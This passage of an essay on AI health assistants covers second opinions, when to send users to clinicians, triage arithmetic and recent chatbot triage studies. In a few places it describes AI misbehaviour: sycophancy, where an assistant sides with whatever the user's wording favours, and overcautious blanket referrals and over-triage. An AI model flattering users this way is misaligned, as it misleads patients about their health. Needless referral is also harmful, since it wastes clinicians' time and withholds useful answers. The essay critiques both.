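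Some patients also recover with time. In Utrecht, 22% of patients who received neither a new diagnosis nor a new treatment improved. Burger and colleagues suggest that information and reassurance may have helped, but they had no control group, so they could not separate that benefit from a placebo effect or the complaint's natural course. Some of these patients would also have improved if they had asked a chatbot instead, and they might have credited the chatbot.

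Second opinions show more mixed results in studies with a comparison group. *Second opinions for spinal surgery*, a review of several small bodies of research on back and neck operations, describes one study in which 44% of patients who received a second opinion had surgery within a year, compared with 75% of those who did not. People who ask for a second opinion about an operation may already be reluctant to have it, so the opinion itself probably explains only part of the gap. After two insurers introduced similar services, surgery fell by 29% among one insurer's members and rose by 9% among the other's.

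The best-controlled evidence comes from a trial of second opinions that were mandatory rather than sought by patients. Althabe, Belizan and colleagues (2004), in *Mandatory second opinion to reduce rates of unnecessary caesarean sections*, randomised hospitals in five Latin American countries. In half of them, any doctor who decided on a non-emergency caesarean first had to get a second opinion based on the best available evidence. Across 34 hospitals and 149,276 deliveries, the policy cut the caesarean rate by 7.3% in relative terms (confidence interval 0.2% to 14.5%), while the researchers had hoped for 25%. Mothers and babies did about equally well in both groups, and the women were equally satisfied. The effect was far smaller than the discrepancy rates in the table might suggest, perhaps because a colleague in the same hospital tends to share the first doctor's habits.

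### Trust in the first doctor

A second opinion can strengthen or weaken the patient's relationship with the first doctor. Some patients in the studies that Greenfield and colleagues reviewed said it had strengthened their trust in the doctor treating them. But in an Israeli survey, 91% of those who had sought a second opinion preferred it to the first. Patients often thought the second doctor listened more, explained more and was friendlier. The second doctor usually has the advantage of not having broken the bad news.

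In *Cancer patients' trust as a motivator to seek a second opinion*, Hillen, Smets and colleagues (2023) recorded 62 second-opinion consultations in the Netherlands. Before the consultation, straight afterwards and two months later, they asked patients how much they trusted their first oncologist. Low trust had motivated 21% of the patients to seek a second opinion. Trust changed little on average, but it recovered among the patients who had come because of low trust. It stayed low among patients whose second opinion differed from the first.

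This fits a simple explanation, that agreement between two doctors reassures a doubtful patient and disagreement confirms the doubt. However, the numbers are small, since 21% of such a group is little more than a dozen people. *Choice of oncologist and influencing factors*, a US study of 110 people with pancreatic cancer, found that those who felt comfortable with and trusted their first oncologist had less than a tenth of the odds of seeing another. Studies that recruit patients when they see a second oncologist will therefore tend to miss those who were content with their first.

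Most patients in the Dutch recordings criticised the oncologist who had referred them, and the second oncologist generally defended that colleague. The defence made no difference to how much the patients later trusted the first oncologist. An assistant should therefore not rely on polite stock phrases, such as telling a worried user "I'm sure your doctor has your best interests at heart". There is little reason to expect such a phrase to repair a relationship if an oncologist defending a colleague in person did not.

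In *Physicians’ Perspectives on the Implementation of the Second Opinion Directive in Germany*, specialists said that conflicting advice can damage trust in the doctor who first recommended surgery and delay treatment while the patient decides. One ear, nose and throat specialist said that the patient "cannot judge who is right". Another doctor thought second opinions could help, because a surgeon who expects the patient to seek one may reconsider the operation and explain it more simply.

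When two doctors disagree, the obvious remedy is for them to talk to each other. *Analysis of motives and patient satisfaction in oncological second opinions*, from a German cancer centre, reports that patients do not generally see even a contrary second opinion as negative. It recommends that the second doctor contact the first if information is missing or a recommendation is hard to follow, before a disagreement unsettles the patient. *A New Approach to Cancer Second Opinions* (Barrett, Leming and colleagues, 2025) describes a free service in Cincinnati built around this idea. Its doctors advise but do not treat, so they do not compete for the patient, and they report quickly to the treating oncologist to agree on a plan.

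Whether patients return to their original hospital after a second opinion also seems to matter. Jahanzeb describes a study of 69 patients in which those who returned were less satisfied than those who transferred to the new hospital. An AI health assistant cannot offer a transfer, so if it leaves a user dissatisfied with her oncologist, she has to go back to him, find another one by herself or go without.

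### What carries over to an AI opinion

The most promising feature of a second opinion is a fresh look at existing information. At Memorial Sloan Kettering, 13 of the 42 helpful changes in treatment followed from a change in diagnosis. Nine of those 13 came from reviewing outside scans or, in myeloma, from reading the scans, tissue samples and lab results together. An assistant with a linked record could notice that three slightly abnormal results from different years form a pattern. But it would often have the radiologist's written report without the scan, and rereading the report will not reveal a tumour the radiologist overlooked.

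A doctor who knows the first diagnosis may not give an independent second opinion. The University of Washington's *Pathologists giving second opinions are influenced by knowledge of first diagnosis* describes an experiment in which 149 pathologists read skin biopsies and then, more than a year later, unknowingly read the same ones again. For a random selection of cases in the second reading, the researchers showed them another doctor's diagnosis, which was always either more severe or less severe than the pathologist's own earlier one. The pathologists' diagnoses shifted towards it, even among those who had said that earlier diagnoses did not influence them at all. Some pathologists changed a correct diagnosis to a wrong one.

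A user who writes "my doctor says it's stress, is that right?" puts an assistant in a similar position, since the question includes the first opinion. The question often reveals the user's own doubts too, and an assistant prone to sycophancy, meaning it tends to agree with the user even when that makes its answers less accurate, may simply take whichever side the wording favours. Human doctors also have social reasons to hold back. According to Jahanzeb, Dutch cancer specialists avoided reporting minor discrepancies to protect their relationships with the doctors who had referred the patients. An assistant has no such relationships to protect and no financial interest in an operation, but the first opinion can still influence its answer.

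The US programme offers a model for the preparatory work. Before any specialist gave an opinion, staff found out why the patient wanted one, obtained the full records and identified the open questions. A chatbot that answers after one message skips these steps. It could at least ask which tests the doctor ordered, what they showed and what the doctor said about them. If a relevant test seems to be missing, it could point this out so that the patient can ask the doctor about it.

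An assistant cannot replace the parts of a second opinion that must be done in person. Of the 13 changes in diagnosis at Memorial Sloan Kettering, three depended on a new biopsy and one on a physical examination. In Utrecht, the most common new diagnosis, which four patients received, was a trapped nerve in the abdominal wall. Doctors find it largely by pressing on the sore spot while the patient tenses the stomach muscles. Many doctors miss this condition, so an assistant can help by suggesting that a patient with years of unexplained pain ask the GP to check for it, but it cannot tell whether she has it by rereading her normal scans.

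An AI assistant also lacks the responsibility that the Utrecht doctors had, because it only advises. When those doctors started a new medicine, they had to prescribe it, and they could see the patient again if it failed. Even the specialists in the US programme, who had the full records and years of training, sent their conclusions back for the patient to review with a doctor who could act on them.

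## Deciding when to send the user to a clinician

An AI health assistant can't examine anyone or prescribe anything, so much of its effect on a user's health depends on whether it sends her to someone who can. Routing means deciding whether to send her, how soon, and to which kind of clinician. The assistant may advise less urgent care than the case needs (under-triage) or more (over-triage). Under-triage can be fatal, while over-triage costs money, causes worry, and takes up appointments that other patients need.

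### The order of the decisions

Hua, Ayubcha and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs for Medical Consultation Are Evaluated Too Late*, tested chatbots in July 2026 with the kind of message a sick person might type. One case began "throwing up feel sick maybe food poisoning". Over the next three messages the patient mentioned being thirsty, having a "sugar problem", skipping an injection and breathing strangely. Together these suggest diabetic ketoacidosis, a dangerous build-up of acid in the blood that needs emergency treatment.

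The assistant should begin by ruling out an emergency. Signs such as trouble breathing, crushing chest pain, weakness on one side, new confusion, heavy bleeding or a plan to end one's life call for an ambulance or an emergency department, whatever the cause. If the user has mentioned one of these, the first line of the answer should tell her where to go now.

If the user hasn't given the facts that would change the urgency, the assistant should ask for them before it gives advice. Chatbots often give advice first. Hua and colleagues ran four cases on each of three models (OpenAI's chat-latest, Gemini 3.5 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4.6), and nine of the 12 first replies gave home-care advice before the patient had answered any questions. A patient who was vomiting got tips on fluids and bland food, and someone who feels ill enough may stop reading there. When the researchers added a short instruction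 to ask first, none of the 12 replies opened with home-care advice.

However, the instruction didn't make the models ask the right question. In further runs, another language model played the patient and revealed only what the chatbot asked about. The diabetes came up before the script required the patient to mention it in one of three runs without the instruction and in none of the three with it. These numbers are tiny, but the remedy is simple. An assistant can ask every user with a new symptom about long-term conditions, regular medicines, pregnancy and recent operations, instead of relying on the model to raise them. If the user has linked a health record, insulin may already be on the medication list. The assistant should also ask what the user plans to do next, because this patient was about to go to sleep.

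The assistant then has to judge whether the problem needs an examination, a test, a prescription, or a decision that somebody must take responsibility for. One such decision is whether to stop a blood thinner before a tooth extraction. The user can read about it, but a clinician who knows why she takes the drug has to decide.

The remaining choices are who should see the user and how soon. Symptom checkers often combine the two. *Symptomate*, the public tool studied in *Demographics, Clinical Content, Use Patterns, and Care-Seeking Intent*, assigns users one of five levels: self-care, a routine appointment, an urgent appointment, the emergency department or an ambulance. Such a scale is good for urgency, but the woman with the ramipril cough, who doesn't need to be seen tonight, does need to be seen at her own GP surgery.

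| What the user reports | Who | How soon |
|---|---|---|
| One side of the face has dropped and an arm is weak | Ambulance | Now |
| Vomiting, skipped insulin, stomach pain and strange breathing | Emergency department | Now |
| One calf swollen after a long journey, breathing normal | Own surgery or urgent care, whichever can assess her for a clot | Today |
| Dry cough three weeks after starting ramipril | Own surgery, by phone | Next working day |
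| Wants to take ibuprofen with a blood pressure tablet | Pharmacist | Before taking it |
| Ordinary cold, eating, drinking and breathing normally | Nobody | Only if a return condition applies |

If the user's own doctor and another service can both see her in time, her own doctor is usually the better choice. If only the other service can, she should go there and tell her own doctor afterwards.

### When self-care is the right answer

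Self-care is right when nothing in the user's account suggests a serious cause, no test or prescription would change what she should do, and she would notice if she got worse and could get help in time. The last condition is easy to forget, but it rules out self-care for a frail man who lives alone and has been confused since yesterday, because he can't reliably judge whether he is getting worse.

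A case from Ramaswamy, Tyagi and colleagues (2026), in *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations*, shows how chatbots can send people to a doctor when they should stay at home. A 24-year-old man has had a sore throat and a slight fever for three days, and he can eat and drink. The physicians who set the standard judged that he should stay at home. ChatGPT Health gave that advice in all 16 versions of the case that included a negative strep test and a normal blood count, but it sent him to a doctor in 13 of the 16 versions without test results.

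If the assistant keeps him at home, it should tell him when to seek care, using signs he can check himself. It might tell him to ring the surgery if his throat is no better in a week, and to go to an emergency department if he can't swallow his own saliva or is struggling to breathe. "See a doctor if your symptoms worsen" is much less useful because he has to work out how much worse they need to get.

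Sometimes the user should just wait for a test result. *What Patients Are Really Looking for When They Turn to AI* (Sim, 2026) reports an example from Ramaswamy, a urologist. He had taken a biopsy of a suspicious mass in a man's bladder, and he predicted that asking a chatbot about it before the result came back would lead to a "three-day anxiety fest". He would rather tell the patient not to think about it. That advice is sensible, but few people can follow it. An assistant could explain that another appointment wouldn't settle the question any sooner, ask when the result is due, and name the problems that shouldn't wait until then, such as being unable to urinate.

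### The threshold for a referral

Many cases are neither an obvious emergency nor an obvious cold. For these, a simple rule is to refer when

p × B > C

where p is the probability that the user has a particular condition, B is how much someone with that condition would gain from being seen, and C is the cost of the visit. Dividing both sides by B gives a threshold: refer when p is greater than C/B.

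Another case in the July study began "leg sore maybe pulled it". Suppose, for illustration, that we measure burdens and benefits in days of good health. A same-day appointment is a burden equal to one day, counting the user's time, fare and worry and the inconvenience to other patients. Someone with a blood clot in the leg gains 100 days on average from having it found today. The threshold for recommending the appointment is then a 1% chance of a clot.

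Based on her first message alone, the chance of a clot might be 0.3%. The expected gain from a visit is then 0.003 × 100 = 0.3 days, which is less than the one day she would lose by going, so she should rest the leg. The assistant then asks a few questions, and she replies that only one calf hurts, it is swollen, she sat through a long journey yesterday and she takes the contraceptive pill. If this raises the chance of a clot to 10%, the expected gain is 10 days and a clinician should see her today.

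The assistant can use the same arithmetic to choose questions. A question is worth asking if a plausible answer would move the probability across the threshold. For example, it's worth asking whether one calf is swollen, but probably not whether she stretched before her last run.

Expected gains also add up across conditions. Suppose a symptom carries a 0.5% chance of a disease for which a visit would bring a benefit of 100 days, and a 2% chance of another for which it would bring 30 days. The total expected gain is 0.5 + 0.6 = 1.1 days, which outweighs the one-day burden of the visit, although neither disease would justify the visit alone. An assistant that considers only the most likely diagnosis will miss such cases.

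The benefit also depends on what the user would otherwise do. The woman on ramipril would benefit from a phone call tomorrow but would gain almost nothing more from seeing an out-of-hours doctor tonight, so the rule favours the call.

The hard part is estimating p. A product team would do better to estimate it from what happened to earlier patients with similar symptoms than from the model's stated confidence. *Single-turn emergency psychiatric triage across 15 frontier AI chatbots* (2026) found that 95.6% of the chatbots' confidence ratings were high, including those for all 23 emergencies they had under-triaged. B and C are partly value judgments, since someone has to decide how many wasted appointments one early diagnosis is worth. I want clinicians and patients to set those figures openly, because otherwise developers will set them by accident when they adjust how cautious the model sounds.

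### What happens across a thousand users

Suppose 1,000 people describe their symptoms to an assistant and 20 of them have an emergency. The assistant has a sensitivity of 90%, meaning it recognises 90% of the emergencies, and a specificity of 85%, meaning it avoids sending 85% of the other users to emergency care. It catches 18 emergencies and misses two. It also sends 15% of the other 980 users, or 147 people, to an emergency department they don't need.

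| Illustrative assistant | Emergencies caught | Emergencies missed | False alarms | Share of those sent who have an emergency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% sensitivity, 85% specificity | 18 | 2 | 147 | about 1 in 9 |
| More cautious: 95% sensitivity, 70% specificity | 19 | 1 | 294 | about 1 in 16 |
| Better informed: 95% sensitivity, 95% specificity | 19 | 1 | 49 | more than 1 in 4 |

Most of the alarms are false even though the assistant is fairly accurate, because so few of its users have an emergency. The cautious version in the second row catches one more emergency but raises 147 more false alarms. By the threshold rule, this is worthwhile only if catching one emergency matters more than avoiding 147 unnecessary trips to hospital, which might be true for a condition that kills within hours. The version in the third row has better information about each user, so it catches the same extra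 emergency with a third of the original false alarms. Asking two more questions is usually an easier way to get closer to the third row than building a new model.

### What happened when the public used chatbots

*Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (Bean, Payne and colleagues, *Nature Medicine*, 2026) provides the best evidence on whether chatbots help people choose the right level of care. The Oxford researchers recruited 1,298 UK adults in late summer and autumn 2024 and randomly assigned them to use GPT-4o, Llama 3, Command R+ or whatever they normally would, which was mostly a search engine or their own knowledge. Each participant read one or two of ten medical scenarios, imagining that they were at home and the events were happening to them. They then chose among staying at home, a routine GP appointment, urgent primary care, the emergency department and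 an ambulance, and listed the conditions they had considered.

Given the scenarios directly, the chatbots named a relevant condition in 94.9% of cases and chose the right level of care in 56.3%. People using the same chatbots named a relevant condition in less than 34.5% of cases and chose the right level of care in less than 44.2%. The control group chose the right level of care about as often as the chatbot users and had 1.76 times their odds of naming a relevant condition.

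Information got lost in both directions between users and chatbots. In 16 of the 30 conversations that the researchers read closely, the user's first message left out facts the chatbot needed, and only seven of those 16 users supplied more later. Some people asked narrow questions, such as whether the problem could be related to stress, which limited what they could learn from the answer. Even so, the chatbots mentioned a relevant condition in 66–73% of conversations, but many users then left it out of their final answer. On average, a chatbot suggested 2.2 conditions, of which about a third were correct. The users' final lists were only slightly more accurate, at 39%, so users were evidently poor at judging which suggestions were correct.

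The chatbots were also inconsistent. Two users described a bleed on the brain in very similar words. One received correct advice to seek emergency care, and the other received advice to lie down in a dark room.

In *AI in primary care*, Payne, Bean and colleagues (2026) describe this as a failure of communication, not simply of knowledge, and conclude that for now chatbots make better secretaries than physicians. The communication explanation seems right for identifying the condition, where accuracy was about 60 percentage points lower when a person was involved. It is less convincing for choosing the level of care, because the chatbots on their own chose wrongly in over four cases in ten. Even with perfect communication, many users would still have been directed to the wrong level of care.

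People in every group also tended to underestimate how serious their scenario was, and the chatbots didn't reliably correct this. An assistant should therefore end the conversation with one clear recommendation about where to go and when, since a user given several possibilities may well pick the mildest.

The participants were reading about pain rather than feeling it, and companies have since replaced all three models. But when the researchers repeated the experiment with language models playing the users, the simulated users did better than real people and predicted real people's results poorly. This is a reason to be cautious about the tests of newer models, which don't include real users.

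### Tests of ChatGPT Health

Ramaswamy and colleagues, at Mount Sinai in New York, tested ChatGPT Health soon after its launch in January 2026, months before OpenAI released a redesigned version in July. They wrote 60 cases and varied the patient's race and sex, any obstacles to getting care, and whether family or friends had played down the symptoms, which gave 960 responses. The prompt required ChatGPT Health to choose one of four recommendations: stay at home, see a doctor within weeks, see one within 24–48 hours, or go to the emergency department now.

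In cases with only one correct triage level, ChatGPT Health was right in 93% of semi-urgent responses and 77% of urgent ones. It did worse at the extremes, under-triaging 33 of 64 emergency responses (51.6%) and over-triaging 83 of 128 non-urgent ones (64.8%), mostly by suggesting a scheduled appointment. It sent no non-urgent patients to an emergency department. In a separate set of textbook emergencies, such as stroke and anaphylaxis, it missed none in 128 responses.

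The 51.6% comes from just four cases covering two conditions, asthma and diabetic ketoacidosis, so it doesn't show that ChatGPT Health misses half of all emergencies. Asthma accounted for 28 of the 33 errors. In *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure*, Fraile Navarro, Sheng and colleagues (2026) gave the basic versions of the same four cases to six other models: GPT-5.3 Instant, GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6, Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3 Flash and Gemini 3.1 Pro. With the original prompt, the models under-triaged 17% of the time. When the researchers rewrote the cases in a patient's words and let the models answer freely, the rate rose to 50%. When they kept the rewritten cases but required a single-letter answer, it fell to 21%.

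Every "missed" emergency in the free answers came with advice to be seen that day, which the scoring counted as the 24–48 hour level. For ketoacidosis, the typical advice was to check glucose and ketones at once, be seen that day, and go to the emergency department if the readings were high or the patient couldn't check them. A physician who reviewed a sample of the free answers judged 20 of 23 safe, and disagreed with the original study about how urgent the asthma case was.

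Fraile Navarro and colleagues make a good case that nobody should quote 51.6% as the rate at which chatbots miss emergencies. However, they didn't test ChatGPT Health itself, and the models may have given different advice in the different formats. Their results also leave a practical problem for users who can't follow conditional advice. "Go now if your ketones are high" is excellent advice for someone with a ketone meter, but someone without one needs to know straight away what to do instead, and that instruction may come at the end of a long answer.

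The Mount Sinai study also found that, in borderline cases, the share of responses that changed the recommended level of care rose from 3% to 13% when family or friends played down the symptoms. Only about half of all the changes were towards less urgent care, and 30 of the 32 made after such a remark stayed within the range the physicians accepted, so the effect is real but less alarming than the abstract's odds ratio of 11.7 suggests. The results on suicide are more worrying. When a man said he had thought about taking a lot of pills, a banner with a crisis line appeared in all 16 responses if he gave only his symptoms, but in none of the 16 if he also mentioned normal blood tests, which have no bearing on whether someone needs a crisis line. An assistant should use a separate check to trigger that kind of help, and nothing else in the record should be able to override it.

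### Newer models

Accuracy has probably improved since the first chatbots. In *Comparison of Diagnostic and Triage Accuracy of Ada Health and WebMD*, which used the details of 37 emergency department patients, ChatGPT 3.5 gave unsafe triage advice for 41% and ChatGPT 4.0 for 22%. *Clinical accuracy, safety, triage, and test-retest consistency of general-purpose large language models* (Xiao, Liao and colleagues, 2026) tested three newer products in July 2026, using 150 questions about breathing and the lungs entered through the products' ordinary websites. On the 50 questions that called for emergency care, ChatGPT-5.5 under-triaged 8%, Gemini 3.5 Flash 16% and Grok 4.1 22%. The two tests are too different to calculate a rate of progress.

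*CARE-Bench* (Hua, Na and Ayubcha, 2026) examined both kinds of error in 11 models. Its 500 cases, rebuilt from real and simulated medical exchanges, present the patient's story in up to three stages. After each stage, the model has to ask for more information, suggest self-care, recommend a non-urgent appointment or recommend urgent care. The table gives results for four of the models. The first figure in each cell is for the model given only the patient's words, and the second is for the same model also given a short instruction to be brief, safe and action-oriented.

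| Model | Urgent cases missed | Other cases wrongly sent to urgent care | Professional care recommended unnecessarily or too soon |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 15.7% → 9.8% | 18.3% → 16.5% | 43.1% → 56.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 19.6% → 13.7% | 10.1% → 8.3% | 34.1% → 48.0% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 15.7% → 23.5% | 14.2% → 8.3% | 61.8% → 35.0% |
| Gemini Pro | 45.1% → 37.3% | 2.8% → 6.0% | 6.5% → 14.6% |

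With the instruction, GPT-5.5 came close to the illustrative assistant with 90% sensitivity and 85% specificity, although "urgent" here includes same-day care as well as emergencies. Gemini Pro raised few false alarms but missed more than a third of the urgent cases. Either model could look reassuring to a buyer who checked only sensitivity or only specificity.

The most common mistake was answering too early. When the right move was to ask for more information, the 11 models did so only 19% of the time without the instruction and 33.5% with it. Usually they recommended a non-urgent appointment instead. These results are limited because GPT-5.5 both helped build the cases and classified every answer, and because a length limit may have cut off up to 14% of the answers given without the instruction before they reached the advice. Still, the July study also found that chatbots gave advice before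 they had enough information.

Adding fixed rules to a model doesn't necessarily make it safer. *Beyond Acuity Accuracy* (Heerschap, Foote and colleagues, 2026) compared two triage tools on 10,030 cases from a US hospital database. The tool that relied on a prompted language model under-triaged 13% of cases, and the one with extra rules under-triaged 30%. Both over-triaged a little under 30%. In a test that ran 40 cases 20 times each, the tool with rules gave each case the same urgency level every time, so a developer who tested only for consistency would have picked the worse tool. Critical care doctors who rated both tools gave their lowest marks for whether the tools had asked enough questions.

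### Why "consult your doctor" on every answer fails

If a developer worried about missed emergencies ends every answer with "please consult your doctor", users learn nothing from the advice about their chance of having an emergency. In the example with 1,000 users, this assistant has 100% sensitivity and 0% specificity, because it gives the advice to all 20 people with an emergency and all 980 without one. A user who receives it still has a 2% chance of an emergency, whereas a user referred by the more selective assistant has an 11% chance.

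She may also stop reading the warning. Hua, Na and Ayubcha cite research showing that clinicians override a large share of the warnings from prescribing software because so many are of little value. Patients may behave differently, but they are unlikely to take a constantly repeated warning more seriously than doctors do. And many users ask the assistant precisely because they want to know whether to consult their doctor, so a standard instruction to do so doesn't answer their question.

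A longer answer can fail in the same way. On 20 May 2026 the same researchers typed "I feel dizzy. What should I do?" into ChatGPT-5.5. The reply included advice to lie down and sip water, more than a dozen reasons to call 911, and a list of common causes. Questions about whether the room was spinning and whether they could walk steadily came only at the end. The medical content was reasonable, but a dizzy person would have had trouble finding the next step.

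If users do follow the blanket advice, their GPs will spend time on healthy people and have less for patients who need care, such as someone with a swollen calf. ChatGPT Health over-triaged in 65% of its responses to non-urgent cases, mostly by recommending a scheduled appointment, which often means seeing the user's named doctor. Patients who have repeatedly been sent in unnecessarily may also hesitate to call when they need to.

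A usable referral gives the user a reason, a deadline and something to say on the phone. For the woman with the sore calf, the assistant could write: "A swollen calf after a long journey can mean a blood clot, and being on the pill makes one more likely. Someone needs to check it today. Ring your surgery now and say: 'One of my calves has been swollen since a long car journey yesterday, and I'm on the pill. Can someone check me for a clot today?' If they can't see you today, go to urgent care. If you become short of breath or get chest pain, call an ambulance."

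The reason lets her judge the advice and explain it to her employer. The deadline guards against a mistake that was common in CARE-Bench, where models that under-triaged an urgent case usually recommended seeing a professional but didn't convey how soon. *Safety Audit of a Large Language Model for Lay Self-Triage*, which used Japanese cases, likewise found that a model repeatedly failed to recommend urgent action in response to warning signs. She needs the sentence for the phone because the receptionist will decide how to handle the call from her first few words, and if she only says "my leg hurts," she may not be seen until next Thursday.

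Chatbots can write a brief summary for a patient to read to a clinician, but they seldom do so unasked. In the July study by Hua and colleagues, none of the 12 ordinary conversations contained such a summary, compared with 10 of the 12 in which the chatbot was instructed to write one. The researchers didn't test whether the summaries helped anyone. A fuller summary for an appointment takes more work, and developers have to measure whether users act on a referral.

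### Users who can't simply see a doctor

"Just because you have access to information doesn't mean you have access to care," Ramaswamy told journalists in October 2026. KFF's poll found that many people turn to AI because they have no regular doctor, can't get an appointment or can't afford one. Even a well-written referral may not get them in to see a clinician.

When a user faces an obstacle to care, an assistant should suggest another way to get care but should not change its rating of how urgent the problem is. In the Mount Sinai cases, ChatGPT Health's urgency ratings did not change significantly when patients mentioned problems with insurance, transport or work, though the test was too small to rule out an effect.

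The threshold rule needs care when the user has to pay for the visit. Suppose that an uninsured woman with the same swollen calf would lose a day's wages and owe several hundred dollars, and that this is as bad for her as losing 15 days of good health. Her threshold rises from 1% to 15%, so under the rule she would stay at home despite a one-in-ten chance of a clot. The assistant should treat that result as a reason to find her a cheaper visit. If a community health centre that charges according to income could see her today, and that visit were only as bad for her as losing two days of good health, her threshold would drop to 2% and she should go.

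In an emergency, the assistant should tell the user to go to an emergency department regardless of cost. Nearly all US hospitals with an emergency department must by law assess and stabilise anyone who arrives with an emergency, whether or not they can pay. The assistant should be honest that the hospital may still bill her, but she can ask about financial assistance after she has been treated.

Someone with no regular doctor needs advice on where to go for the current problem and how to find a doctor for the next one. For example, a man with a single high blood pressure reading doesn't need urgent care, but he needs someone to measure it again in a month and in a year. The assistant could help him find a practice that is taking new patients and write his request to join. In England, a pharmacist can check his blood pressure in the meantime, and he can call NHS 111 at any hour if he is unsure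 where to go.

The danger of a long wait is that the problem changes while everyone assumes the appointment will take care of it. Campos's father faced a months-long wait for a dermatologist. An assistant can tell such a patient what is safe to try meanwhile, which changes mean they should be seen sooner, and how to ask to join the cancellation list. It can also suggest asking the GP to write to the specialist for advice, which sometimes makes the appointment unnecessary. If waiting that long would be unsafe, the assistant should say so plainly and suggest another way to get care.

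The users who most need help deciding whether to see a clinician may get the worst advice. DeVerna, Yan and colleagues (2026) point out in *Opportunities and Risks of Generative AI through the Health Information Journey* that chatbots answer health questions less accurately and less consistently in languages other than English, and that people with low health literacy or few local services are among those most exposed to unreliable answers. Developers who test routing only on well-written English messages will not learn how it works for these users.

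A user who has already been turned away is the hardest to help, because repeating the referral will sound as if the assistant hasn't listened. The assistant should ask what the clinician examined, what they ruled out and what has changed since. If nothing has changed and the clinician's explanation fits, the user may only need to know which changes would be a reason to go back. But nobody has examined the woman whose GP blamed stress for the tightness in her chest. She could ring the practice, ask for a different doctor and say: "I get tightness in my chest when I climb stairs, and it now starts after one flight instead of two. Nobody has examined me for a heart problem. Who can do that today?" If the tightness comes on while she is resting, or doesn't ease within a few minutes of stopping, she should call an ambulance, whatever the GP said last time.

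## Checking whether the assistant really disagrees with the doctor

Users often tell an assistant what their doctor advised, and the assistant may favour something else. It should be slow to conclude that it disagrees with the doctor, because it is comparing its own view with a patient's memory of a short appointment. A few checks can establish whether there is a disagreement.

### The checks

The assistant should first find out what the doctor advised. People shorten what they hear, so a user may report "he won't give me antibiotics" when the doctor said "you don't need antibiotics today, but come back on Friday if it's no better". The assistant can ask for the doctor's words as closely as the user remembers them, and for anything in writing. A photograph of the pharmacy label shows the drug and the dose, and a clinic letter often gives the doctor's reason too.

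Next, the assistant should ask what the doctor knew. The doctor may have seen a kidney test, or remembered that the obvious drug once gave the user a rash. To find such facts, the assistant can suppose that the advice is right and work out what would have to be true of the user. If the answer is something ordinary, the assistant should ask about it before objecting. Chatbots often skip such questions. *Large language models provide unsafe answers to patient-posed medical questions* (2025), in which physicians graded chatbots' answers, lists this among the faults and gives the example of a chatbot that answers a question about "period bleeding" without asking whether the patient has been through menopause.

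Guidelines also differ between countries and change over time. An assistant trained mostly on American sources may mistake a British GP's normal practice for an error, or hold a doctor to an outdated rule. It should find out where the user is being treated and look up what doctors there currently recommend.

The decision may also be preference-sensitive, meaning that several options are medically reasonable and the choice depends on what the patient values. Parsons's *Dr. ChatGPT Is Getting Remarkably Good at Diagnosing Health Problems* describes two 68-year-old men with the same slow-growing prostate cancer. One is otherwise healthy and can't bear to leave a cancer untreated, so he chooses treatment. The other has advanced heart failure, which threatens him more than the tumour does, and his doctor recommends monitoring. An assistant that compared both plans with a single "correct" treatment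 would object to one of them, although both are sound.

If none of this accounts for the difference, an error may be the best explanation. But these checks should never delay an urgent warning. If the next tablet could do serious harm, the assistant should say so at once and ask its questions in the same message.

### Three cases

A 67-year-old woman takes methotrexate once a week for rheumatoid arthritis. An out-of-hours doctor has prescribed trimethoprim for a urinary infection, and she asks the assistant whether to take it with food. Both drugs interfere with folate, which the bone marrow needs to make blood cells, and trimethoprim can also slow the kidneys' removal of methotrexate. Together they can shut down the bone marrow, sometimes fatally, even at the low doses of methotrexate used for arthritis.

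The assistant should tell her not to take the trimethoprim until she has spoken to a pharmacist or the prescriber today, and ask her to read out both labels, since a linked medication list may be out of date. British and American prescribing references both warn against combining trimethoprim with methotrexate. If she does take both, it is hard to think of anything the doctor could have known that would make the prescription safe. Even if the doctor told her to skip this week's methotrexate, she should still call, because the drug stays in the body's cells for weeks. Her preferences don't justify the combination either, since other antibiotics treat most urinary infections.

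An error therefore remains the best explanation. Hospital clinics often prescribe methotrexate, so it may have been missing from the list that the out-of-hours doctor saw. If so, the assistant has information the doctor lacked. It should add that she still needs treatment for the infection. If she has already taken some of the tablets and has a fever, mouth ulcers or unusual bruising, she needs an urgent blood test.

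In the second case, a GP has examined a student with a sore throat and refused him antibiotics. The student is in a lot of pain and thinks the GP didn't take him seriously. The GP may not have refused outright, because British GPs sometimes give a back-up prescription to use if the throat doesn't improve. The GP also looked at his tonsils, felt his neck and took his temperature. Under British guidance, GPs use signs like these to decide who is likely to benefit from antibiotics, and the assistant has none of them.

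American doctors more often take a swab and prescribe antibiotics if it shows streptococcus, so an assistant that follows American practice may wrongly treat the lack of a swab as a missed step by the GP. The date can matter as well. In December 2022, during a surge in serious streptococcal infections, NHS England temporarily lowered the threshold for giving children antibiotics, then withdrew that advice in February 2023.

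So the assistant has no good reason to think the GP was wrong. It can explain that antibiotics shorten a sore throat by less than a day on average. It should also ask what has changed since the appointment, though a new warning sign wouldn't show that the GP had made a mistake.

The third user is a man of 45 with a slipped disc and pain down one leg. A surgeon has advised an operation, but physiotherapy is also reasonable. The assistant should ask the man whether the surgeon called the operation necessary or only recommended it, and whether his foot is getting weaker. Growing weakness could explain the surgeon's advice. New numbness between the legs or trouble passing urine would make this an emergency.

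Without such signs, the choice depends largely on the man's circumstances and preferences. Surgery usually relieves the leg pain sooner, but after a year, people who started with physiotherapy and painkillers have done about as well on average, though some of them have had surgery by then. A roofer who can't work may want the quicker relief, while someone who dreads the anaesthetic may prefer to wait. The surgeon recommended one of two reasonable options, which isn't an error, but the man may not have heard much about the other.

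### How often an objection is right

Suppose that 5% of the recommendations users report are wrong, and that an assistant objects to 80% of the wrong ones and 10% of the sound ones. Out of 1,000 recommendations, it objects to 40 of the 50 wrong ones and 95 of the 950 sound ones. Only 40 of its 135 objections, about 30%, are right. As with false alarms about emergencies, most of the objections are mistaken because sound advice is so much more common.

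| Illustrative situation | Wrong recommendations per 1,000 | Right objections | Mistaken objections | Share of objections that are right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No questions about context | 50 | 40 | 95 | 30% |
| Questions halve the mistaken objections | 50 | 40 | about 48 | 46% |
| Users with strong doubts, no questions | 150 | 120 | 85 | 59% |
| Users with strong doubts, with questions | 150 | 120 | about 43 | 74% |

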